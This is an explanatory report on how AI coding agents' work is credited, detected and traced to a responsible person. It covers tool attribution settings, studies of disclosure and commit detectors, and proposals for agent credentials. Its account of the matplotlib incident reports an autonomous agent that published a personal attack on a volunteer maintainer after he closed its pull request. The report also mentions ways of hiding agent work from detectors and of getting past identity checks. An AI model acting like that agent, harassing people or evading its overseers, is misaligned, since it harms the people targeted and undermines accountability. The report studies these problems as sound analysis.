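| Cursor on the user's machine | "Made-with: Cursor" | Separate settings for the editor and the command-line program |
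| Cursor's cloud agents | Cursor as author, the user as co-author | No setting, as of April 2026 |
| Visual Studio Code | None since May 2026 | `git.addAICoAuthor` |

Brewpirate's unofficial copy of Claude Code's documentation shows that users can replace the default co-author line with any text or with nothing. Newer versions also accept a single setting, `"attribution": false`. VelvetShark warns that versions before 2.1.281 reject this setting and then ignore the user's whole settings file. A settings file can also forbid the agent to read files containing secrets, as Anthropic's published example does, so a developer with an old version who tried to remove the co-author line could lift that ban by accident.

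Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can add a co-author line to commits with the name "Codex" and a no-reply address. According to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, the line appears only if the user has enabled the `codex_git_commit` feature, which OpenAI's *Config basics* lists as experimental and off by default. But Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* that Codex adds the line unless the user removes it. OpenAI's documentation is the better evidence, though the default may have changed after Vaughan wrote in March.

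OpenAI's sample file illustrates the setting with the value "Jane Doe <jane@example.com>". A user who entered a real colleague's name this way would produce commits that credit the colleague with the agent's work.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has marked commits in several ways. In early 2026 a user complained in the forum thread *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?* that the editor had begun to list itself as co-author. A few weeks later the default was "Made-with: Cursor", according to a reply in the thread *Bug Report*. Cursor's cloud agents instead commit under Cursor's own identity and add the user as co-author, as a reply in *Commit attribution opt-out ignored* explains, and the editor's attribution switch doesn't affect them. In April they had no separate switch either, according to *Autonomous Commit Attribution* (2026).

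Even a user who changes the right setting may not get the expected result. *Attribution settings not working* describes one setting for the editor, another for the command-line program, and a known bug that made Cursor ignore both when it ran inside certain other editors. A reader therefore can't tell from the presence or absence of Cursor's mark whether the developer wanted to disclose or hide its use.

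### Three releases of Visual Studio Code

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, can add GitHub Copilot as a co-author when the user commits from the editor. The setting for this has at least three values. `off` adds nothing, `chatAndAgent` credits Copilot if a chatbot or agent helped with the change, and `all` also credits it for inline completions, the short suggestions that appear as someone types.

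Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that the default changed in three consecutive releases. The table combines release dates from Microsoft's *VS Code Blog* with what users and journalists found.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Apparent default |
|---|---|---|
| 1.117 | April 22 | `all`: users found Copilot credited after accepting inline completions |
| 1.118 | April 29 | `chatAndAgent`, in a brief test by the German news site heise |
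| 1.119 | May 6 | `off`, judging by later news reports |

Microsoft gave little notice of the first change. According to heise's *WTF*, some users deleted the line from their commit messages by hand, but it reappeared after publication. Several reported that the editor credited Copilot when they had not used it.

Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes Vasyura, a developer involved in the change, who wrote that there was "no ill intent by evil corporation". Some customers expected the editor to mark AI-generated code, and many similar tools already did. By the time the article was published, Microsoft had switched the feature off by default again.

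The motive is believable, and a company that has to track AI-written code would find such a mark useful. But the way Microsoft introduced it made the mark unreliable. A commit from late April can list Copilot as co-author of work it didn't do, and a few weeks later the same developer can commit a whole feature written by Copilot with no mention of it. The number of Copilot co-author lines over those weeks would therefore rise and fall for reasons unrelated to how much people used the tool.

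A false line is also troublesome to remove, because correcting a commit in Git's history means replacing that commit and every later one. A project at 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile networks, opened an issue titled *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* to correct a single commit.

The developers also had personal reasons to object. One user quoted by Windows Central feared appearing to use an AI tool that their company had not approved. An employer who saw the line could not tell from the commit that an editor had added it by default.

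### Advertising and undeserved credit

Some developers object to these lines even when they are accurate. In *Allow disabling "Made-with: Cursor" commit trailer*, a user asks for plain, professional messages and says some teams forbid any reference to AI tools in commits. The user had told the agent not to mention Cursor, but the line appeared anyway. Linux kernel developers complained that their tag advertised proprietary products.

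A neutral line, like the kernel's later "Assisted-by: LLM", discloses the use of AI without advertising a product. The Claude Code documentation gives "Generated with AI" as an example of replacement text. But if a team bans every mention of AI, anyone who later investigates a fault in its code will start without knowing that an agent may have written it.

The other common complaint is that the tool did too little to count as a co-author. In the Hacker News discussion *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, one user reported getting the co-author line after autocomplete changed a single variable name, and another after accepting a typo correction. The first user pointed out that by this standard every code formatter should be a co-author too.

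A stronger objection is that a line used for both a corrected typo and a whole feature doesn't help a reviewer decide how carefully to read. The kernel's tag has the same problem. `chatAndAgent` was a sensible compromise in this respect, and "Made-with" at least avoids a claim of authorship.

The user who complained about Cursor's co-author line objected mainly because Cursor offered no way to opt out. They threatened to move to Claude Code, which adds the same kind of line by default but lets users turn it off. When users can do this, a missing line doesn't show that a commit was written without AI.

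### How often developers disclose

Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, examined 14,300 commits from 7,393 GitHub repositories, dated from January 2023 to December 2025. A program sorted them by the wording of their messages:

| Type of message | Example | Share of commits |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit credit to an AI | "Generated by Copilot" | 29.5% |
| Acknowledgement of help | "ChatGPT helped" | 1.0% |
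| Mention of a tool only | "Adding Copilot support" | 64.8% |
| No mention | | 4.8% |

Kraishan concludes that AI use is widespread, at 95.2% of commits, and that developers are strategic about admitting it. The 95.2% figure doesn't support the claim that AI use is widespread, because Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools, so nearly all of them were bound to mention one. Many of the "mention only" commits probably involved no AI. A developer can add Copilot support to a program by hand, and the search terms apparently included "cursor", which is also an ordinary word for a position in a text or database.

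For the same reason, 29.5% isn't the share of AI-written commits that disclose AI use. The search would have missed a developer who used an agent and deleted every trace of it. Kraishan also reports keeping only repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), but 92.8% of the commits in the sample came from repositories with fewer.

Of the commits that mentioned Claude, 80.5% credited it explicitly, compared with 12.2% for ChatGPT, 9.0% for Copilot and 8.6% for Cursor. Kraishan suggests that Anthropic's emphasis on transparency has shaped what its users expect of each other. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code adds the co-author line by default, so its users could reach 80% without being more open than Copilot's users, as long as most of them left the setting alone.

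The trend over time fits this explanation too. Explicit credit was close to zero in early 2024, reached 6.0% in July 2025, jumped to 58.9% in September and then settled at around 40%. Social norms rarely change that much in two months, but a tool that marks its own commits can spread quickly. In Horikawa and colleagues' later monthly comparisons, Claude Code's marked commits rose from 0.3% of the total in July 2025 to 10.8% in August 2026. The kernel's figure for its own tag is similar, at about 10%, but contributors there were supposed to add the tag under a rule.

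Kraishan also asked whether disclosure attracts scrutiny. Among 3,239 pull requests, those that explicitly credited an AI received an average of 3.68 comments, 20.7% more than the 3.05 for those that only mentioned a tool. The share of comments containing questions was 23.1% higher (38.4% compared with 31.2%). The number of formal reviews did not differ significantly, and the tone of the comments was nearly neutral in both groups.

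This is mildly reassuring for developers who fear a hostile reaction, but they have to choose between disclosing an AI's work and submitting the same work unmarked. Kraishan instead compared disclosed work with pull requests that mentioned a tool for any reason, many of which people may have written themselves. Commits mentioning Claude, which had the most explicit credit, also drew fewer questions than those mentioning Copilot or Cursor, so differences between projects may matter more than disclosure does.

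### Recognising an agent without its mark

A missing co-author line would matter less if agents wrote in a recognisable style, because software could then restore it. Horikawa and colleagues tested this with 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 well-established GitHub repositories that had each received at least one pull request from an agent. The commits came from three 15-month periods: one before AI assistants, one before coding agents became common, and one from June 2025 to August 2026.

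To train and test a detector, they needed commits whose origin they already knew, so they relied on the marks that AI tools leave. Copilot, Cursor's agent, Devin and Google Jules have their own accounts, and Claude Code adds a co-author line. They counted a commit as human if it had no recognised sign of AI and did not come from a known bot. They left out Codex because these rules did not identify its commits, which is unsurprising given that its co-author line is off by default. The human commits therefore presumably include some of Codex's work.

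They then masked the marks by deleting lines with attributions, links to tools and standard templates, and replacing any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They trained the detectors on commits from one group of repositories and tested them on commits from others. Some detectors relied on 32 measurements, such as message length and the number of changed lines, while others relied on which words occurred.

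| What the detector used | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 measurements | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.473 |
| Words in the message and the code change | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
| Words in the message only | 0.859 | 0.320 | 0.534 |
| Words in the code change only | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |

AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human commit. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1, so 0.859 is fairly good. Precision is the share of flagged commits that agents made, and recall is the share of agents' commits that the detector flags.

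The table also shows that adding the code to the message did not improve the AUC, and that the code alone was much less useful for detection. Agents' commits are detectable mostly because their messages are long. In a typical repository, the median message from Claude Code had 73 words and the median human message had 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository and month, the AUC of the word-based detector for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600.

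A developer could mostly remove message length as a clue by telling the agent to keep its commit messages short. People's own messages have also become longer since 2020, which reduces the difference in length.

Asking a language model doesn't solve the problem. On a sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol reached an AUC of 0.802 after seeing 16 examples, about the same as the detector that used 32 measurements.

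### Why most flagged commits are human

The best precision in the study was 0.332, so about two thirds of the commits that this detector flagged counted as human. The reason lies mostly in how rare agents' commits were. They made up only 5.9% of the test set. Precision depends on that share as well as on the detector:

```
precision = share × recall ÷ (share × recall + (1 − share) × false-positive rate)
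```

The false-positive rate is the share of human commits that the detector wrongly flags. Horikawa and colleagues' figures imply a rate of about 0.063. Putting the numbers in gives:

```
0.059 × 0.497 ÷ (0.059 × 0.497 + 0.941 × 0.063) = 0.0293 ÷ 0.0886 = about 0.33
```

Suppose Ana Ruiz's company runs the detector on 10,000 commits, 590 made by agents and 9,410 by people. The detector flags about 293 of the agents' commits and misses the other 297. It also flags 6.3% of the human commits, or about 593. People therefore wrote about two-thirds of the 886 flagged commits.

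A false-positive rate of 6.3% is harder to tolerate when it applies to a particular person. A developer who had made 100 commits by hand could expect about six to appear on the list. Ben Okafor, who writes long explanations for his colleagues, would probably have more, since the detector responds mainly to long messages.

With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would change with the share of agents' commits like this:

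| Agents' share of commits | Share of flagged commits that agents made |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5.9% | 33% |
| 20% | 66% |
| 50% | 89% |

A flagged commit would be more likely to come from an agent than a person only if agents made more than about 11% of the commits. To reach 90% precision at the share of agent commits in the study, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.35%, roughly 18 times lower than its actual rate. Even among the 1% of commits that the detector with 32 measurements scored highest, precision was 31.6%, and these included only 5.3% of the agents' commits.

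The true precision may be higher than these figures indicate, because agents probably made some of the "human" commits without leaving a mark. In the MIP\* = RE project, where agents made every commit, nearly 72% had no mark. Under this study's rules, those commits would count as human, and a detector that correctly flagged them would appear wrong.

But results could also be worse in practice. Masking removes only the mark and leaves the rest of the commit typical of the agent, including its long message. A developer who wants to hide an agent's work can also shorten or rewrite the message, or combine several commits into one. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't know which has the larger effect. Either way, Ruiz's company couldn't tell which of the 886 commits on its list belonged there.

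### New agents and new habits

The detectors' training data had included other commits by the agents they were meant to detect. To test the detectors on a new agent, Horikawa and colleagues removed one agent at a time from that data, along with every repository in which it appeared.

The AUC of the detector with 32 measurements fell to 0.702 on Claude Code's commits. The word-based detector, which had been the best, fell to 0.524, little better than guessing. At the threshold chosen for the known agents, the 32-measurement detector found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits, or roughly 700 out of 141,034. A company that relied on it could have concluded that hardly anyone used Claude Code.

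Results for Cursor, Devin and Google Jules were much better, with AUCs of at least 0.893 for the detector with 32 measurements. But there were only 75 commits by Devin and 313 by Jules. A high AUC also did not prevent false accusations. For Jules, the AUC was 0.921 but the precision was 0.021, so the detector wrongly flagged nearly 50 human commits for each commit it flagged correctly.

A detector can also become less accurate on a known agent. One trained on commits from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot that July, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August, although nobody had changed the detector. During the dip, fewer of Copilot's messages contained "Initial plan", a stock phrase from its workflow; the share had fallen from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April. The detector had apparently relied on this phrase, which could disappear whenever GitHub or a project changed how it merged pull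 requests.

### The easier question behind an F1 of 0.96

*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) seems to contradict these results. It reports an F1 score of 0.96 for a system that identifies coding agents from their pull requests. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the best possible score is 1.

The 0.96 comes from a test that included no human work. Ghaleb gave the system 33,580 pull requests already known to come from one of five agents, and its task was to identify which one. The test therefore could not measure how often the system would mistake a person's work for an agent's. Codex accounted for 64.9% of the pull requests, so a system that always answered "Codex" would have been right about two thirds of the time.

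The 0.96 is also an average weighted toward common agents. When all five agents count equally, F1 is 0.84, and for Claude Code alone it is 0.56. A pull request also has more text than a single commit, since it has a title and description and may contain several commits.

Ghaleb did test the harder question of whether a person or an agent was responsible. AgenTag scored 0.89 on this test, which used a balanced sample. Suppose, as a rough reading of that score, that the system recognises 89% of agents' work and wrongly flags 11% of people's work. If agents' share were 5.9%, as among the commits above, precision would be:

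```
0.059 × 0.89 ÷ (0.059 × 0.89 + 0.941 × 0.11) = about 0.34
```

That is almost exactly what Horikawa and colleagues found. The two studies therefore disagree much less than their headline numbers suggest.

A weighted F1 can also be misleadingly high on unbalanced data. Horikawa and colleagues' best detector had a weighted F1 of 0.919 despite a precision of 0.332, because human commits dominate the average. A program that detected nothing and labeled every commit as human would have scored about 0.91.

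In an earlier paper, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb reported an F1 of 97.2% and recommended that maintainers use such models to flag pull requests that are likely to be AI-generated. That test also involved only known agents, and the model missed 43% of Claude Code's pull requests. Ghaleb's later work is more careful and corrects part of the earlier paper. The first paper said Codex writes unusually detailed commit messages, but AgenTag's analysis of the same pull requests found that they are unusually short. The first analysis had measured how much a feature helped to identify Codex without checking whether Codex's values for it were unusually high or low.

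AgenTag can still help someone who already knows that an agent wrote a pull request and wants to know which one, for example to look for a fault that a particular agent tends to introduce. It also recognised reasonably well when a pull request came from some agents it had not seen before, with an AUC of 0.84. Ghaleb found that at least 5% of the 6,618 pull requests that a widely used dataset labels as human contain explicit signs of an agent, which a simple text search can find.

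### Acting on a detector's score

Horikawa and colleagues recommend using detectors to decide which commits to review first, not to establish who wrote them. If reviewers have time for only a few commits, a list where agents wrote a third of them is more useful than a random selection where agents wrote 6%. A false alarm then takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't harm anyone's reputation.

Horikawa and colleagues argue that projects that need to know about AI use should ask for it, for instance with an automated check for a disclosure line before anyone merges a commit. Such a check can confirm that the line is there, but not that it is true. It would work better if contributors had to add a line to every commit, including one for "no AI", because anyone hiding AI use would then have to lie or leave an obvious omission. Horikawa and colleagues also suggest that the makers of agents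 use signed information that survives when someone edits or combines commits.

None of this would settle a dispute about a contribution that has already arrived unmarked. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. No agent was marked in the commits, and the evidence does not show who was right.

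The maintainer didn't need to know whether an AI agent wrote the change before asking the contributor to split it up and explain each part, because a change of that size is hard to review whoever wrote it.

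## An agent with no known owner at matplotlib, and proposals for agent credentials

The media player's maintainer could not establish whether an agent had written the pull request. In February 2026 the maintainers of matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language, knew that a contributor was an agent because it didn't hide the fact, but for days nobody could find out who ran it.

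### Pull request 31132

The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, an autonomous-agent program released only weeks earlier. Willison (2026) recounts that the account opened pull request 31132 in response to an issue labeled "Good first issue" that described a possible small speedup. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the pull request. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, and linked to it from the pull request.

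Shambaugh gave his side in a series of four posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He later published activity records that show the account working day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, with the attack eight hours in. Willison linked to Shambaugh's first post on Thursday, February 12, so the Tuesday was February 10 and the attack appeared that night or early on the 11th. The agent also published an apology, with February 11 in its web address. A copy at Longterm Wiki begins "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer".

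Matplotlib required a human in the loop for new code. By February 23, when Matteo Golin proposed that another project adopt the same policy, posting AI-generated content through bots or agents was "strictly forbidden", and offenders risked a ban or a report to GitHub. Jehudi (2026), who quoted the policy in a reply to Golin, thought this too strict because an agent might help someone who writes poor English. Under Matplotlib's later *Contributing guide*, contributors are responsible for whatever their tools produce, and the pull request form has a section for AI disclosure. Agents still may not open pull requests or comment by themselves.

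Another reason to refuse this request was that Shambaugh wanted a beginner to learn from the task. He had found the speed-up himself and spent longer describing it than he would have needed to write the code. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have merged anyone's version.

### Looking for the operator

Shambaugh replied on the pull request that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct. He added that personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but he held off to see what happened. The operator would have lost one GitHub account in a ban. Shambaugh could ask only the agent for a correction, and it had posted an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments he saw supported the agent.

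He therefore asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. To rule out impostors, he wanted the owner to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. The owner could do this anonymously.

A comment was posted from the agent's account denying that the operator was responsible, on the grounds that a boss can dismiss a subordinate but an operator can do little more than add a note to a prompt. This argument is poor because an operator can also switch the agent off.

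The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. According to the statement Shambaugh published, the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to schedule its own work: find projects, fix faults, open pull requests, answer comments and blog about all of it.

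The operator supervised the agent through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied asking for the attack or reading it before publication. One sentence of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably a slip for "didn't". After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it "you should act more professional".

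The agent also had a file describing its personality, which it was allowed to edit. The published version described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. The operator did not know when some of these lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The 59 hours of activity and the speed at which long posts appeared make it unlikely that a person was pretending. They are weaker evidence against the operator's involvement, because an agent can run continuously and still receive an instruction in the eighth hour. There is little evidence about the operator's involvement besides the word of an anonymous person with a motive to play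 down their own part.

According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server. Releasing the agent's logs instead might have settled the matter. Shambaugh had asked for the agent to be shut down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record.

Someone eventually explained part of what had happened, but not why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh called the apology half-hearted. He had found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. The operator faced almost no consequences.

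### Joining an agent to its principal

Existing law can hold a principal, the person or organization an agent acts for, liable even for acts the agent only appeared to have permission for, so that outsiders need not investigate every claim of authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to AI and cites a case in which Air Canada had to answer for what its chatbot told a customer. The chatbot's owner was known in that case, whereas Shambaugh would have had to find the agent's principal before using such a rule.

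South and colleagues propose that agents carry proof of whom they act for. They build on two widely used standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to another, such as letting a calendar read flight times from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way for an OpenID provider, such as Google, to confirm who the person is.

Suppose Ana Ruiz, the invented programmer, wants her agent to fix a fault in a charting library that accepts agents' work. Under the proposal she would go through these steps:

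1. Ruiz logs in to her OpenID provider, which issues a signed ID-token with information about her. Ordinary logins already work this way.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. It gets an Agent-ID token with a unique identifier and, if she likes, details such as the system's documentation and known limitations. A company that supplies agents could do this step automatically.
3. She signs a delegation token that authorises the agent to act for her. It contains a hash of each of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent without detection.
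4. The agent presents these credentials when it tries to open a pull request. GitHub, or any other service that trusts the provider, checks the signatures, the hashes, the expiry date and the permitted actions before granting access.

In simplified form, the delegation token might contain this:

```
user:       hash of Ana Ruiz's ID-token
agent:      hash of the agent's Agent-ID token
may:        open pull requests and answer reviews in example/charts
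expires:    December 12, 2026
revocation: (web address where services can check for withdrawal)
log:        (web address for records of the agent's actions)
signature:  Ana Ruiz
```

If the agent misbehaves on December 8, Ruiz can withdraw the delegation without changing her own password. Services that check the revocation address will then reject the agent, but others may keep accepting the token until December 12. South and colleagues warn of this risk when agents skip the full sign-in procedure and present tokens directly, which saves time but gives the service less assurance that the token is still valid.

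The line stating what an agent may do is the hardest part of a credential to write. Ordinary software can enforce rules about resources, such as which repository or folder an agent can open, but not rules about tasks, such as "be polite to maintainers". South and colleagues suggest that the user describe the limits in plain language, a language model translate them into precise permissions, and the user then approve the result. In their example, an agent may use all folders for one project except those with financial records. They concede that users may overlook mistakes in the translation, and that a malicious prompt could cause the model to grant overly broad permissions.

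Unlike a kernel developer's sign-off, Ruiz's signature on the delegation comes before the agent has done any work, so it shows that she authorised the agent, not that she has read its code. That makes her at most a guarantor in Smith's sense. The signature may not even show that she authorised the agent, because if her signing key is unlocked on the laptop where the agent runs, as in the earlier example of a signed commit, the agent could sign its own delegation.

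### Identifying one instance of an agent

An earlier proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), starts from the AI system rather than its user. It would give an ID to each instance, which is roughly one chat session or one running agent. The ID would consist of a unique identifier and other information, or links to that information. The paper tentatively suggests including documentation of the system, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

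In one of their scenarios, a user's agent starts to spam discussion forums without the user noticing. Each forum can block the agent and report its ID to the deployer, the company that runs the AI system. After several reports about the same ID, the deployer investigates and can shut the agent down. This would help if the user is careless or asleep, and the forums wouldn't need to know who the user is.

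The scheme must withstand three kinds of attack. Someone might alter an ID on its way to the forum, forge one in a known company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures deal with the first two. Preventing the third requires a cryptographic link between the ID and everything the agent sends.

South and colleagues, who include Chan, suggest that such an ID could be the basis for the Agent-ID token. Combining the two would let a maintainer contact both the person who authorised the agent and the company that can switch it off.

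MJ Rathbun had no such company behind it. The operator ran the agent and rented models from several providers, each of which saw only part of the agent's work. Chan and colleagues leave agents that people run themselves largely to future research. They suggest a free, automated service for issuing IDs, modelled on the one Let's Encrypt runs for the certificates that secure websites.

### What the maintainer would have seen

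Suppose GitHub had required delegation credentials in February 2026 and MJ Rathbun had presented a valid one.

| Shambaugh's question | What he could learn in February | What he could learn with a credential |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an agent? | Yes, from its profile and website | Yes, from the Agent-ID token |
| Who runs it? | Nobody knew | A name, or a pseudonym tied to a login |
| What may it do? | Nobody knew | The permitted actions and the expiry date |
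| Who can stop it? | GitHub, or an operator he couldn't reach | GitHub, or an operator he could contact |
| Did the operator ask for the attack? | Nobody could prove it either way | The same, unless the log included the operator's instructions |

He would still have closed the pull request, because matplotlib did not accept work from agents, regardless of who owned them. But some hours later, he could have written to a person and asked them to take the post down.

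Contacting the operator might not have helped. When the agent told this operator about the angry reactions, the operator sent it one short remark. An operator who tells an agent to answer its own comments could also let it answer complaints about itself, so a service would have to require an address that a person reads. But operators have a much better reason to reply if they can lose their access to GitHub or be sued under their own name.

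A credential's list of permitted actions would probably have made no difference. It could have barred the agent from publishing a website, but the operator wanted the agent to blog, and software that checks permissions can't distinguish a blog post reporting a bug from one attacking a volunteer.

More seriously, this operator might not have had a meaningful credential at all. They had given the agent separate accounts to keep their personal data away from it. They could have skipped a voluntary scheme, and if GitHub had required one, they might have registered with a throwaway email address, since South and colleagues allow a delegation to rest on an email account. The record would then contain three valid tokens but only a placeholder identity. AICID, the proposed identifier for AI scientists, has the same weakness.

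### Where the proposals stand

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025) said that such schemes were still in early development and that it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, had published a paper on agent identity a month earlier.

On February 5, 2026, days before the events at matplotlib, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST's notice describes the draft as a request for feedback on a "potential project" to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

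In a blog post that drew on those comments, NIST warned against returning to outdated security practices in the rush to use agents, and noted that identity systems had had many of the same problems for decades. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, followed on October 27. NIST has also published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. None of this is yet a standard that GitHub could adopt.

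The NIST draft may not suit open-source projects when it is finished. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes it as covering agents with access to an organisation's internal systems. An employer knows its staff and can give each agent an account, whereas matplotlib receives work from strangers. The matter is unsettled even inside government. In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported an official's admission that US agencies had no unified system for identifying AI agents.

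Agent credentials have developed faster in online payment. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists several protocols from Google, Visa, and OpenAI with Stripe for agents that buy things. Google's protocol has the user sign an authorisation tied to the contents of the transaction. Chan and colleagues expected IDs to be most useful in payments and in services through which agents contact people. Shops and card companies lose money when an agent buys something its owner never wanted, so they have a reason to pay for the checks. Volunteers who lose time to agents have no comparable budget for checks.

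### Costs, borrowed credentials and sub-agents

Few small projects could run such checks themselves, but they wouldn't have to if GitHub ran them, just as it already checks commit signatures. The operator would bear most of the remaining inconvenience, which South and colleagues compare to setting up a new email program and logging in to one service after another. But projects would then depend even more on GitHub, and those that take patches by email, like the Linux kernel, would have to build their own checks.

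Chan and colleagues recommend that services continue to admit agents without IDs and perhaps limit how much they can do. A project that accepts agents could, for example, allow each agent without a credential a single open pull request and allow agents with credentials more. That would protect the maintainers' time without shutting out every hobbyist. For a project like matplotlib, which wants no agents, credentials are useful mainly when an agent ignores the rule.

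Thieves can copy credentials, but an early expiry date and narrow permissions limit the damage. In September, NIST (2026) completed general guidelines on protecting such tokens from misuse. *Provable Authority* goes further, with a credential that works for only one action. On GitHub, Ruiz could approve one particular commit, and a thief could do nothing else with her approval. But she would have to approve every commit, and South and colleagues expect people who see too many requests to grant them without looking.

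Renting a credential is harder to prevent because its owner cooperates. Someone could pay a student $50 to register as the principal of 200 agents. Chan and colleagues think people will hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation, though they compare the problem to adults buying alcohol for minors. A student with no plans to write software has little reputation to lose. The student could still withdraw the delegation after complaints, and a service could cap the number of agents per person. But if anyone treated the name as proof of guilt, the student would be blamed for what the payer's agents did. Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to rely on an ID alone.

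Agents can also pass work to other agents. Ruiz's agent might ask a second one to test the fix, and the second might ask a third. South and colleagues propose that each receiving agent state precisely what it believes it may do, and keep a record once either the user or the first agent approves it. If the first agent approves it, a misunderstanding can pass down the chain without any person seeing it. It would be safer if no agent could pass on more permission than it had and every credential in the chain could be traced back to Ruiz.

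Chan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an agent that creates sub-agents to make fraudulent phone calls. Each sub-agent's ID links to the original agent, so the police can trace a call to the person responsible. They admit that the links are easy to break. A user can copy the instructions into a new session by hand, and the new agent then appears to have no parent. A service could refuse agents without a traceable principal, but it can't detect the missing link if somebody has registered a new principal for the new agent.

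### Pseudonyms

Many open-source contributors work under pseudonyms. They may want to keep a hobby from an employer, or may live where supporting certain projects is unsafe. A rule that every agent must be traceable to a legal name would affect these contributors, most of whom have done nothing wrong, as soon as they used an agent.

The proposals carry privacy risks even if no project sees a person's name. An OpenID provider could follow a person's agents from one service to the next. If a company keeps a list of which ID belongs to which customer, someone could steal it or a government could demand it. South and colleagues discuss two technical remedies. The provider can give a person a different pseudonym at each service, or the person can hold credentials that reveal one fact at a time, such as "this agent has a registered principal".

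How much a maintainer needs to know depends on the purpose. A pseudonym is enough to get an explanation or have an agent stopped, if someone reads the messages. kody-w explained the Gastown change under an account name, and Shambaugh's test with the key would have shown that he was talking to the right person without identifying them. Someone using a pseudonym can also face some consequences. If GitHub gave each principal one lasting pseudonym, a ban could cover all of that person's agents in every project on the site.

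Nobody can collect damages for defamation from a pseudonym, so a claim requires the owner's legal name. The provider could keep that name and release it only under a court order. This seems a fair compromise for agents that publish material about people, but the provider would have to pay to check identity documents and would hold a list that somebody may steal. It would be excessive for an agent that only corrects spelling mistakes.

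Any rule that requires agents to show credentials also puts honest operators at a disadvantage. MJ Rathbun presented itself as an agent, so GitHub could have asked it for a credential. An operator who wants to avoid this can tell the agent to pose as a person. South and colleagues point to credentials that prove someone is human without revealing a name. Requiring one from every contributor would prevent this evasion. At matplotlib, the newcomers for whom Shambaugh had reserved the issue would then have to prove they were human before making their first contribution.

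## Court filings and published text, where a named person must answer

Scott Shambaugh had to appeal publicly to find out who ran the agent that attacked him. A US federal court seldom has to search for the person responsible for a document, because it must strike any filing that nobody will sign. By 2023 lawyers were submitting AI-drafted text to these courts, sometimes citing cases that don't exist, and judges have had to decide who is responsible for it.

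### What a signature certifies

In federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one of a party's lawyers to sign every written motion and similar paper. People without a lawyer sign for themselves. According to Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, the paper must also give the signer's address, email address and telephone number, so a placeholder identity would not satisfy the rule.

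Anyone who signs or files a paper, or later argues for it, certifies four things to the best of their knowledge, after an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances:

1. The paper has no improper purpose, such as harassing the other side.
2. Its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing the law.
3. Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation.
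4. Its denials of the other side's factual claims are justified.

An invented case is not existing law, so a lawyer who cites one without looking it up breaks the second promise. That promise goes further than the kernel's Signed-off-by line, which certifies the right to submit code but not its quality, and is closer to what Rennie and colleagues wanted from a guarantor. But Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court papers without thinking about what the signature means.

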